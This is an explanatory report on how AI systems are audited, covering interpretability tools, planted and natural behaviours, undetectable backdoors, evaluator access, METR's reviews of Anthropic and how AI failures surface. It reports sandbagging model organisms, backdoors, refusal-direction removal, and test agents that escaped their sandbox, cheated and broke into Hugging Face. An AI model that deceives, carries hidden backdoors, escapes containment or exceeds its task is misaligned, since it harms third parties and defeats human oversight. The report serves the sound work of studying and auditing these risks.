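Here h is the original activation and v is a pattern that represents gender in this model. The term ρv̂ is the amount of that pattern already present, so subtracting it makes the activation neutral. The auditor then varies λ between −1 and 1 to move the activation from one gender towards the other, and records how the decision changes.

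This test found that the decisions depended substantially on attributes such as gender, even where changing words in the text suggested little or no bias. A different set of changes to the text supported the result. The test shows that a model would respond to gender if its activations represented it strongly enough, but not that gender decided a particular applicant's case. The family's expert could use the same method to test whether the insurer's agent responds to age, but only if she thought to check for it. She would also need access to the activations, which companies are reluctant to grant. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) proposes a way to measure the extent to which additional data or computing power could make up for less access.

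### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues found a way to get an answer key without planting behaviours in a model. Their automated investigator, CHIVE, which traced a coding error to the misleading names "max" and "min", produced thousands of such explanations, mostly of responses to real users' prompts. Because CHIVE measures the effect of each edit to a prompt, researchers can test whether a tool helps to predict that effect.

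The test worked as follows:

1. A predictor model read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt.
2. It estimated the probability that the edit would change a particular behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it had changed it by at most 15.
3. Some predictors could also use a tool that reads activations, up to five times. The tools were activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders.

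None of the three tools improved the predictions. The result was the same with predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 adjusted the prompts and settings overnight.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it seldom connected them. The NLA's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour. The predictor had to infer the link from hints, which misled it about as often as they helped.

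Karvonen and colleagues re-examined the published NLA case studies, including the one in which mentions of Russian led researchers to faulty training data, and found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in each case from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens a common defence of these tools, that they suggest ideas for an investigator to check by other means. An investigator with several plausible guesses may still benefit from a tool that favours the right one.

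The predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. In most of these cases, an investigator would do better to edit the prompt and see what happens. Activation-reading tools matter most for questions that no prompt edit can settle, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested affected its choice. The tools failed on questions with known answers, which is a reason to trust them less on questions nobody can check.

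Training models to predict their own behaviour worked better. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on the results of earlier edits. The models also became better at predicting their behaviour in conversations from a different source and in questions with misleading hints, and came close to Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy. In a separate test, a model trained on the same facts about another model predicted that model equally well. The training therefore seems to teach a model how it tends to behave without giving it special access to its own workings. When models were trained to explain themselves in their own words, their explanations helped weaker models predict the trained models' behaviour but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

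### How well planted behaviours stand in for natural ones

The same kinds of tools had helped in games where researchers planted the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planting a behaviour leaves something conspicuous in the activations. For example, if researchers train a model to keep a word secret, a tool may find that word in the activations even though it appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, as the names "max" and "min" were, so nothing in the activations stands out.

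The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily tools find it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small models one of three harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed each habit about equally often, but the tools' success still varied widely. The most realistic method, building the habit into the model's ordinary training, often made it harder to find. Habits that a model had learned by imitating another model's output were generally even harder to find.

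In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that planting a behaviour can make a model's conversation and written reasoning noticeably worse. Measures of this damage helped predict how well interpretability tools recovered the behaviour. Success rates from auditing games therefore probably overstate how well white-box tools find behaviours that arise naturally.

In other ways the games may be harder than real cases. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to sandbag, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that came to sandbag on its own might discuss the plan in its chain of thought. The *AuditBench* models were trained not to confess. If the insurer's agent had picked up a preference for cheap decisions by accident, it would not have had this training, so a few direct questions or reruns might expose the preference.

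### Behaviour that inspection cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest developer can sometimes hide a behaviour from every practical form of inspection. The behaviour is a backdoor, a mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision by slightly altering the input. In the paper's example, a company that trains a bank's loan model could sell applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

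The proof shows that a developer can hide such a backdoor in any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories, if the investigator can only send the model inputs and read its decisions. If she also has the weights and training data, the proof covers only certain simple types of model, far simpler than a modern language model. Both results assume that some mathematical problems used in cryptography are too hard for any efficient program to solve. "Undetectable" here means that no efficient method can find the backdoor, even though the model contains it.

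*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that a backdoor cannot have this protection if it is planted in one common way, by influencing the model only through the labels on its training examples. For such a backdoor to work, the training process must be able to learn from those examples which inputs set it off. A defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the same rule. This does not help against a developer who writes the backdoor into the weights or tampers with the random numbers used in training, as in the 2022 proof. The defender also has to obtain examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which may be the hardest part.

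Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to reduce the danger without finding the backdoor. The developer could prove mathematically that it trained the model as agreed, or the bank could add random noise to each application before the model reads it. The proof requires a lot of computation and works only when the customer can specify the whole training process. Adding noise fails if the developer has prepared for it. A customer therefore still has to trust the developer to some extent, even after a thorough inspection.

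### Investigating a company without an answer key

Nobody can calculate what share of the important facts Anton Valukas missed in his investigation of General Motors, because there is no complete list to check his findings against. To test his methods the way auditing games test interpretability tools, somebody would have to plant misconduct in a working company, along with e-mails about it and employees who remembered it, and then send in investigators who knew nothing about it.

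Researchers have tested parts of this work. Hartwig's police trainees questioned students about a staged theft, and Blair and Maron looked for documents that the lawyers' searches had missed. Neither experiment measured how often a full investigation of a company reaches the truth. An investigation like Valukas's therefore has no score to compare with the low scores in some auditing games, so those scores are weak evidence that AI systems are harder to investigate than companies.

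## Who is allowed to look inside an AI system

The family's expert has a court's permission to inspect the insurer's model, but most outsiders have no such permission. The law gives several groups the power to inspect a company's files, but an AI developer usually decides whether anyone may examine its models.

| Power | Who can use it | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A party to a lawsuit | Relevant documents, data and objects that the other side holds |
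| Subpoena | Litigants, prosecutors, some agencies and legislatures | Records and testimony, including from people outside the case |
| Inspection | Regulators of certain industries | Premises, records and equipment, with no lawsuit |
| Freedom-of-information request | Anyone | Records that government agencies hold |

These powers can be used to examine a model, since weights are data and internal test results are documents, but each applies only in certain circumstances. The family can use discovery because it is suing. A journalist who suspects that the agent has mistreated other patients has no lawsuit, and the US Freedom of Information Act does not cover private companies. Even if a public agency had bought the agent, the agency could usually withhold the seller's trade secrets.

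The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. Elsewhere, outsiders mostly depend on contracts for access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that developers typically negotiate separate terms for each outside assessment, and that the public rarely sees those terms.

### Inspection under a court order

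Courts can order a company to reveal secret software on condition that the experts who read it keep it confidential. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered New York City's crime laboratory to give a defendant's expert the source code of a program that interpreted mixtures of several people's DNA. The expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program sometimes dropped data from its calculations in ways its users might not notice. The city defended the program as reliable. The public could not read the code until 2017, when the news organization ProPublica persuaded the judge to lift the secrecy order.

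Companies may try to set harsher terms. In a New Jersey murder case, the maker of a similar program, TrueAllele, offered a review that would have exposed the defence to $1 million in liability if secrets got out. In 2021 an appeals court ordered the company to provide access under a protective order instead.

Source code explains less about a language model, because the code mostly describes the arithmetic, while the weights determine the behaviour. The family's expert would need the weights, or a way to run the same version of the model. The insurer may have neither if it rents the model from a developer. The family would then have to subpoena the developer, which can ask the judge to limit the burden and protect its trade secrets.

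Lawyers suing OpenAI have inspected some of its training data. In a suit by authors, the two sides agreed that the lawyers would read it at an OpenAI office, on a computer without internet access. In the *New York Times* case, the plaintiffs spent more than 150 hours searching the data on machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 OpenAI's engineers erased the search results on one of them. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the original file names and folders, so the plaintiffs could no longer use it to show where OpenAI had used their articles. The plaintiffs said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional.

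### Black, grey and white boxes

A developer that lets outsiders examine a model can choose how much access to give them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access.

| Access | What the outsider can do | A use in the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought | Submit invented patient files and compare the decisions |
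| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probability of each word | See how close the agent came to approving the stay |
| White-box | Inspect all the internals and retrain the model | Change the activation pattern for old age and watch the decision |

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that querying a model is not enough, because an auditor can miss behaviour that her questions do not trigger. They also asked for "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

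Charnock and colleagues treat this surrounding information and the time available as separate questions from access to the model. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An evaluator with full access to the activations but only four days may learn less than one who can only ask the model questions but has two months and the company's earlier results.

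The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues believe that black-box access with minimal information currently counts as best practice. If they are right, a developer could follow the code without letting evaluators see any of the model's activations.

### Why developers refuse

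Developers worry first about theft, because even limited access can reveal trade secrets. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to reconstruct the final layer of two older OpenAI models from the word probabilities that the company's service returned. An evaluator who works for several companies may also accidentally carry knowledge from one to another.

Access can also be misused. Evaluators sometimes receive a version of a model that refuses nothing, so that they can measure its full abilities. A dishonest evaluator could use that version to plan a cyberattack. Training data and logs can also contain personal information, and supervising evaluators takes staff time.

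Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can let evaluators run white-box tests through a controlled interface, without giving them a copy of the weights. They also suggest temporary accounts, records of what each evaluator opened, confidentiality agreements and reading rooms on the company's premises, all of which other industries use. These measures deal fairly well with theft and misuse, but less well with what an evaluator remembers afterward. Cryptographic tools could let her test a model without seeing anything secret, but they are still too slow or awkward for routine use on large models.

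### How much access an audit needs

Access has drawbacks, so it helps to know when an auditor could manage with less. Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen and Daniel Ho studied this in November 2026 in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They repeatedly trained a small neural network to act as the auditor, varying how much of the target model it could access, how many queries it could make, and the network's own size, which they used as a measure of computing power.

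| Task | What helped most |
|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | Data and computing power |
| Notice that a developer has swapped one answer for another | Access |
| Recognize a lie by a language model | Access to one hidden layer |

In the fairness task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. A larger network reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the network was large enough. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which the auditor can see without special access.

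The more queries the expert can send, the smaller the gap she can reliably detect. Suppose she sends the insurer's agent *n* invented files for patients over 80 and *n* for younger patients, and it refuses about half of each group. The standard error of the measured gap, roughly the amount by which chance typically distorts it, is √(0.5/*n*). With 50 files per group, that is 10 percentage points, so chance could easily hide a real gap of 10 points. With 5,000 per group, it is 1 point. She needs permission to send 10,000 files for this, but not white-box access.

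The second task imitated a dishonest developer. When the auditor submitted an input, the developer returned the model's response to a similar one, chosen so that the decision changed but still looked plausible. Auditors were scored by the probability that they rated a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. An auditor who saw only the decision scored about 0.50 with any amount of data or computing power. On average, also seeing the raw score behind the decision raised that probability by 0.08. The last hidden layer added another 0.06 and the first added 0.05, while the middle one added almost nothing. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model.

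For lie detection, the study used four open-weight language models and the lies collected for *Liars' Bench*. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised an auditor's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers scored 0.90, while an auditor with one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts scored 0.92. An auditor with both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98.

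These scores fell sharply on kinds of lies the auditor had not trained on. With full access and all the data, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie the auditors for two of the models did no better than guessing. More data often made this worse, and more access sometimes did too, probably because the auditor learned the peculiarities of its training examples. Access that looks decisive in a benchmark may therefore add little in a real case, where nobody knows in advance what kind of lie to expect.

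The first two tasks also used tiny models with three hidden layers, and the study never gave the auditor the weights. An auditor with the weights could rerun the input and compare the answers, which would make the swapped answers in the second task easy to catch. Still, the results suggest that a developer that refuses to show activations could negotiate by offering more queries instead. The extra queries would be a reasonable substitute in a fairness audit but a poor one for detecting manipulation.

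### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments under several arrangements. Anthropic concluded in a report published in August 2026 that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means acting on goals their developer did not intend. METR's reviewers read the internal version, which contained material that Anthropic removed before publication.

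In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would probably have been more reassured than the reviewers were.

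Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. METR states that its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's check.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

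| Assessment | What METR saw | What Anthropic removed from METR's text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal risk report | Nothing |
| November 2026, research speed | Internal data, interviews, the internal risk report | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stated purpose for the November redactions was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Evaluators who see more secrets have more to redact, which makes the outcome less surprising. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they have to take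 METR's word for what the withheld evidence showed.

One difference between the two versions of the August report did become public. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version said AI made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to the private version, the central estimate was just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

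In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar commitment. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set out conditions for evaluators working inside the companies.

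Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) said both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring any evaluator from working inside two companies at once. The second measure would protect secrets but make it harder for an evaluator to notice that one company's safeguards are weaker than another's. Another source told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial secrets can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

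Two days after that story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person METR team nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors have. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact the evidence behind that analysis, as the November assessment showed. OpenAI kept a similar right when outside researchers investigated its agents' breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

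People who favour outside scrutiny disagree about how much secrecy is compatible with it. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential, so auditors should see them and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as financial auditors do. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Several contributors work for organizations, including METR, that carry out such assessments and might gain from a larger market for them.

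Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the comparison with financial auditing holds yet. Accountants check a company's books against settled rules, but nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If only a few insiders see the evidence, other researchers cannot argue about what it means, and the standards may never develop. METR itself describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, which supports her argument. Her argument is weaker for questions with clear answers, such as whether a company ran the monitoring software it promised to run, because a confidential audit can settle them.

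An evaluator's independence also depends on who chooses and pays it. Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators, and a company can avoid one whose last report was embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

### What companies disclose, and laws that require audits

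The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclose each of 100 kinds of information, from the sources of their training data to their models' effects on the economy.

| | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, the highest | 95 |
| Average in 2025 | 41 |
| xAI and Midjourney, the lowest | 14 |
| Average in 2024 | 58 |
| Average in 2023 | 37 |

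The fall since 2024 is partly due to new questions in the 2025 edition and the addition of companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing things they used to. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. They published many test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. The index rewards disclosure without establishing that the disclosures are true.

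Some legislators want to make audits compulsory. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois passed the first US state law requiring large developers of advanced AI to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would create federal audit requirements. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill by Anthropic that resembled the FRONTIER Act but was stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would also have overridden much state law.

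An older law shows that requiring audits can achieve little. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit for bias. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in the following months and found audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer can decide that its tool falls outside the law's definition and publish nothing. A law that covers a handful of very large AI developers should be easier to enforce, but its value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see.

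### Weights that anyone can download

Outsiders can study an open-weight model without permission and publish everything they find. Other researchers can download the same weights and check the work, but nobody outside Anthropic can check METR's redacted evidence.

For example, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured how much of certain books open-weight models had memorized. They gave each model the text preceding a passage and multiplied the probabilities it assigned to each of the next 50 tokens, so they did not have to wait for it to produce the passage. For the product to exceed one half, the average token needs a probability of about 98.6%, which is very unlikely unless the model has memorized the passage. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B met this standard for 42% of the first Harry Potter book. The news organizations suing OpenAI had to fight for millions of conversations to study a similar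 question. Unlike weights, which show only what a model can produce, those conversations can show what users received.

Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that in each of the 13 open-weight chat models they examined, a single direction in the activations largely controlled whether the model refused harmful requests. Removing that direction made the models comply. The finding helps explain how safety training works. It also supports the developers' argument about misuse, because anyone with the weights can remove the direction, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

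Open weights don't include an insurer's logs, and developers seldom release the training data with them. In the transparency index, two developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81, but three of the most influential open-model developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30. So a researcher can often detect a habit in a model without being able to trace its source. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, since it publishes both the weights and the training data for its OLMo models.

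### Which model is running

An inspection is useful only if the inspected model is the one that made the decisions. In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, adjusted for conversation, to LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. That version took second place. The downloadable version later came 32nd.

A developer can publish a hash of a model's weights, the same kind of fingerprint that protects a log, and an auditor can check that the file she inspects matches it. But this does not show that the developer's servers use that file. To show that, the developer could use chips that produce a signed statement of which software they have loaded, or provide a cryptographic proof that a given answer came from the weights with the published hash. Such proofs require far more computation than producing the answer, so they are impractical for most large models.

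Outsiders can also check which model a service is running by comparing replies. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to 31 commercial services offering Llama models and to their own copies of the weights, then tested whether the two sets of replies could plausibly have come from the same model. Eleven of the services failed the test. Companies often compress a model to save money, which can change its replies without any intent to deceive. The test works best when the outsider has a trusted copy of the model, so it is difficult to apply to a closed one.

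A dishonest company could also recognize the auditor and show her a better-behaved model, as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. Auditors can make this harder by sending some of their queries through ordinary customer accounts. The insurer's agent has no such accounts, but the family's expert can check the model she inspected against the logged letter. If she can run that model on the same prompt and see its probabilities, she can calculate how likely it was to write each word of the letter. A few unlikely words would mean little, because the software picks words partly at random. If many words were nearly impossible, a different model or a person probably wrote the letter, or somebody changed the prompt in the log.

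## How corporate harms and AI failures came to light

The family's expert could inspect the insurer's model only because a patient had fallen and her family had sued. Investigations of companies also tend to start when someone notices a problem and tells an outsider, and researchers have tallied who these people are.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies became public between 1996 and 2004.

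| Who exposed the fraud | Share |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| News media | 13% |
| Regulators of particular industries | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |

Stock analysts also exposed fraud, as did short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Auditors and the SEC have the clearest duty to look for fraud, but together they exposed only about as many cases as employees did.

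Of the employees who spoke up and whose names became public, 82% said their employer had responded by firing them, pushing them out or changing their duties. Money seems to encourage people to take this risk. A US law gives people who report fraud against the government a share of the money recovered, which matters most in health care because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Health care companies also differ from other companies in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

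For its 2024 report, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveyed its members about 1,921 cases they had investigated. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, about three times as many as internal audits did, and employees gave about half of the tips. Most of the cases involved people stealing from their own employer. A company has a strong reason to want tips about such theft, but it is probably less eager to hear about harm it does to outsiders.

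### Estimating what nobody catches

Both counts leave out frauds that nobody exposed. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck and his colleagues used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had shredded Enron papers, to estimate how many there are. Andersen's other clients needed new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts closely. Investors and journalists were suspicious of these companies too.

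Suppose that a fraction *f* of companies commit fraud, whoever audits them. Outsiders normally catch a fraction *d* of the frauds, and under the extra scrutiny they catch a larger fraction, *D*. Then

(fraud exposed at other companies) / (fraud exposed at former Andersen clients) = (*f* × *d*) / (*f* × *D*) = *d* / *D*.

The unknown *f* cancels out. Since *D* cannot exceed 1, *d* cannot exceed the ratio. For example, if 2% of other companies and 6% of Andersen's former clients were found to have committed fraud, outsiders would normally catch at most a third of frauds. The ratio in the real data was also about a third. From this, the three economists estimated that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

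The method fails if Andersen's clients were already more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues found little sign of this, but they could compare the two groups only on what was visible. If the new auditors also missed some frauds, the normal detection rate is even lower than a third.

### Tobacco, Volkswagen and Meta

By 1950, epidemiologists had linked smoking to lung cancer without seeing any tobacco company's files, but they could not tell what the companies knew. In 1994, seven tobacco executives told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A few weeks later, in May, an anonymous sender calling himself "Mr. Butts" mailed about 4,000 pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco. In a 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer had written that the company was in the business of selling "an addictive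 drug". Merrell Williams, a paralegal, had secretly copied such papers at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson.

The leak showed lawyers what kinds of documents existed. Minnesota sued the industry that August, and the lawsuit forced companies to release millions more pages, including research they had tried to protect as privileged.

Volkswagen's emissions fraud came to light through outside testing, without a leak. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in the back of diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They published the results in May 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although the same model passed the official laboratory test. The measurements did not show why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, then admitted in September 2015 that its software detected the test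 and reduced emissions only during it. In 2017, Moritz Contag and colleagues published an analysis of the cars' software that identified the code responsible.

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook (now Meta), copied thousands of pages of internal research in 2021 and gave them to *The Wall Street Journal*, the SEC and Congress. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that this figure covered only girls who already had such issues. States began an investigation and sued in 2023, and discovery gave them many more documents, including the chat about Mosseri's slides that Meta had tried to withhold as privileged. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay 29 states $17.1 billion. According to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, the judge approved the deal after a hearing at which she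 again raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege. The parties settled before a verdict, so nobody knows how much of the states' case the jury believed.

### Who notices first when an AI system fails

**Users** notice faults that show up in a single conversation. OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people on 25 April 2025, users soon posted examples, and the company began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI later disclosed that some of its expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the results of its automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good.

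**Outside researchers** are better placed to find a pattern across many people. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. They had the scores, bills and medical records of nearly 50,000 patients at one hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, which a single patient could not have discovered from her own score. The software predicted what a patient would cost, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

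**Victims** may notice the harm without knowing that software was involved. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 because a facial recognition program had matched his driving licence photo to a shoplifter on video. He held the shoplifter's picture next to his face to show that they were different people. He learned about the program only because a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. Similarly, the letter that the insurer's patient received may not mention an AI agent.

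**Developers** find many failures in their own tests, as Google did with its accidental penalty on a model's reasoning. Outsiders then learn only what the company publishes or somebody leaks. In September 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In tests, the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within authorized tasks. Reuters quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards. This suggests that the tests worked, but outsiders cannot check how bad the failures were because they cannot use an unreleased model.

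**Staff** sometimes tell reporters things their company has not announced. In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, both companies had found such models hard to contain or control. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. The report gave outsiders a warning but no transcripts or test results to check, and employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues.

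Court cases can make private conversations public. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI after finding months of ChatGPT conversations on his phone. Their complaint says that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that no one intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that the complaint quoted the conversations selectively. Florida sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT in June 2026, and eight more states did so in October, according to Tech Policy Press.

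The Raines could read the transcripts without a court order, whereas *The New York Times* fought for years to get logs of other people's chats. But a family's copy contains only the conversation, so the family needs discovery to learn who at OpenAI saw the flags and why they did nothing.

### How the Hugging Face breach became known

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part. They were trying to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

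| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents causes an outage inside OpenAI, and its security staff investigate |
| 7 July | OpenAI approves a restart of the experiments it had paused |
| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
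| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds credentials that Hugging Face had already identified as stolen |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort warnings from its security software, and that several of these warnings together revealed the intrusion. Its staff then had AI agents reconstruct events from a log of more than 17,000 actions, which took hours instead of the usual days. They first tried leading commercial models, but these refused to read the log because it was full of real attack commands, so the staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it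 on their own computers.

Hugging Face could tell from the log that an AI system had carried out the attack, but not who was running it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the companies made the connection. OpenAI's staff were investigating the alert of 19 July, which at first seemed unrelated, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the theft and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

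OpenAI had much richer records than Hugging Face, but they did little good until someone had a reason to read them. They included the agents' transcripts, with chains of thought in which many of the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company learned of the breach only a week afterwards, because its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

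### The terms of the outside inquiry

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, carried out the only outside inquiry for which OpenAI opened its records. OpenAI did not pay them. The table shows what they agreed with the company.

| | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices |
| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI |
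| Main model involved | No permission to query it |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had improvised |
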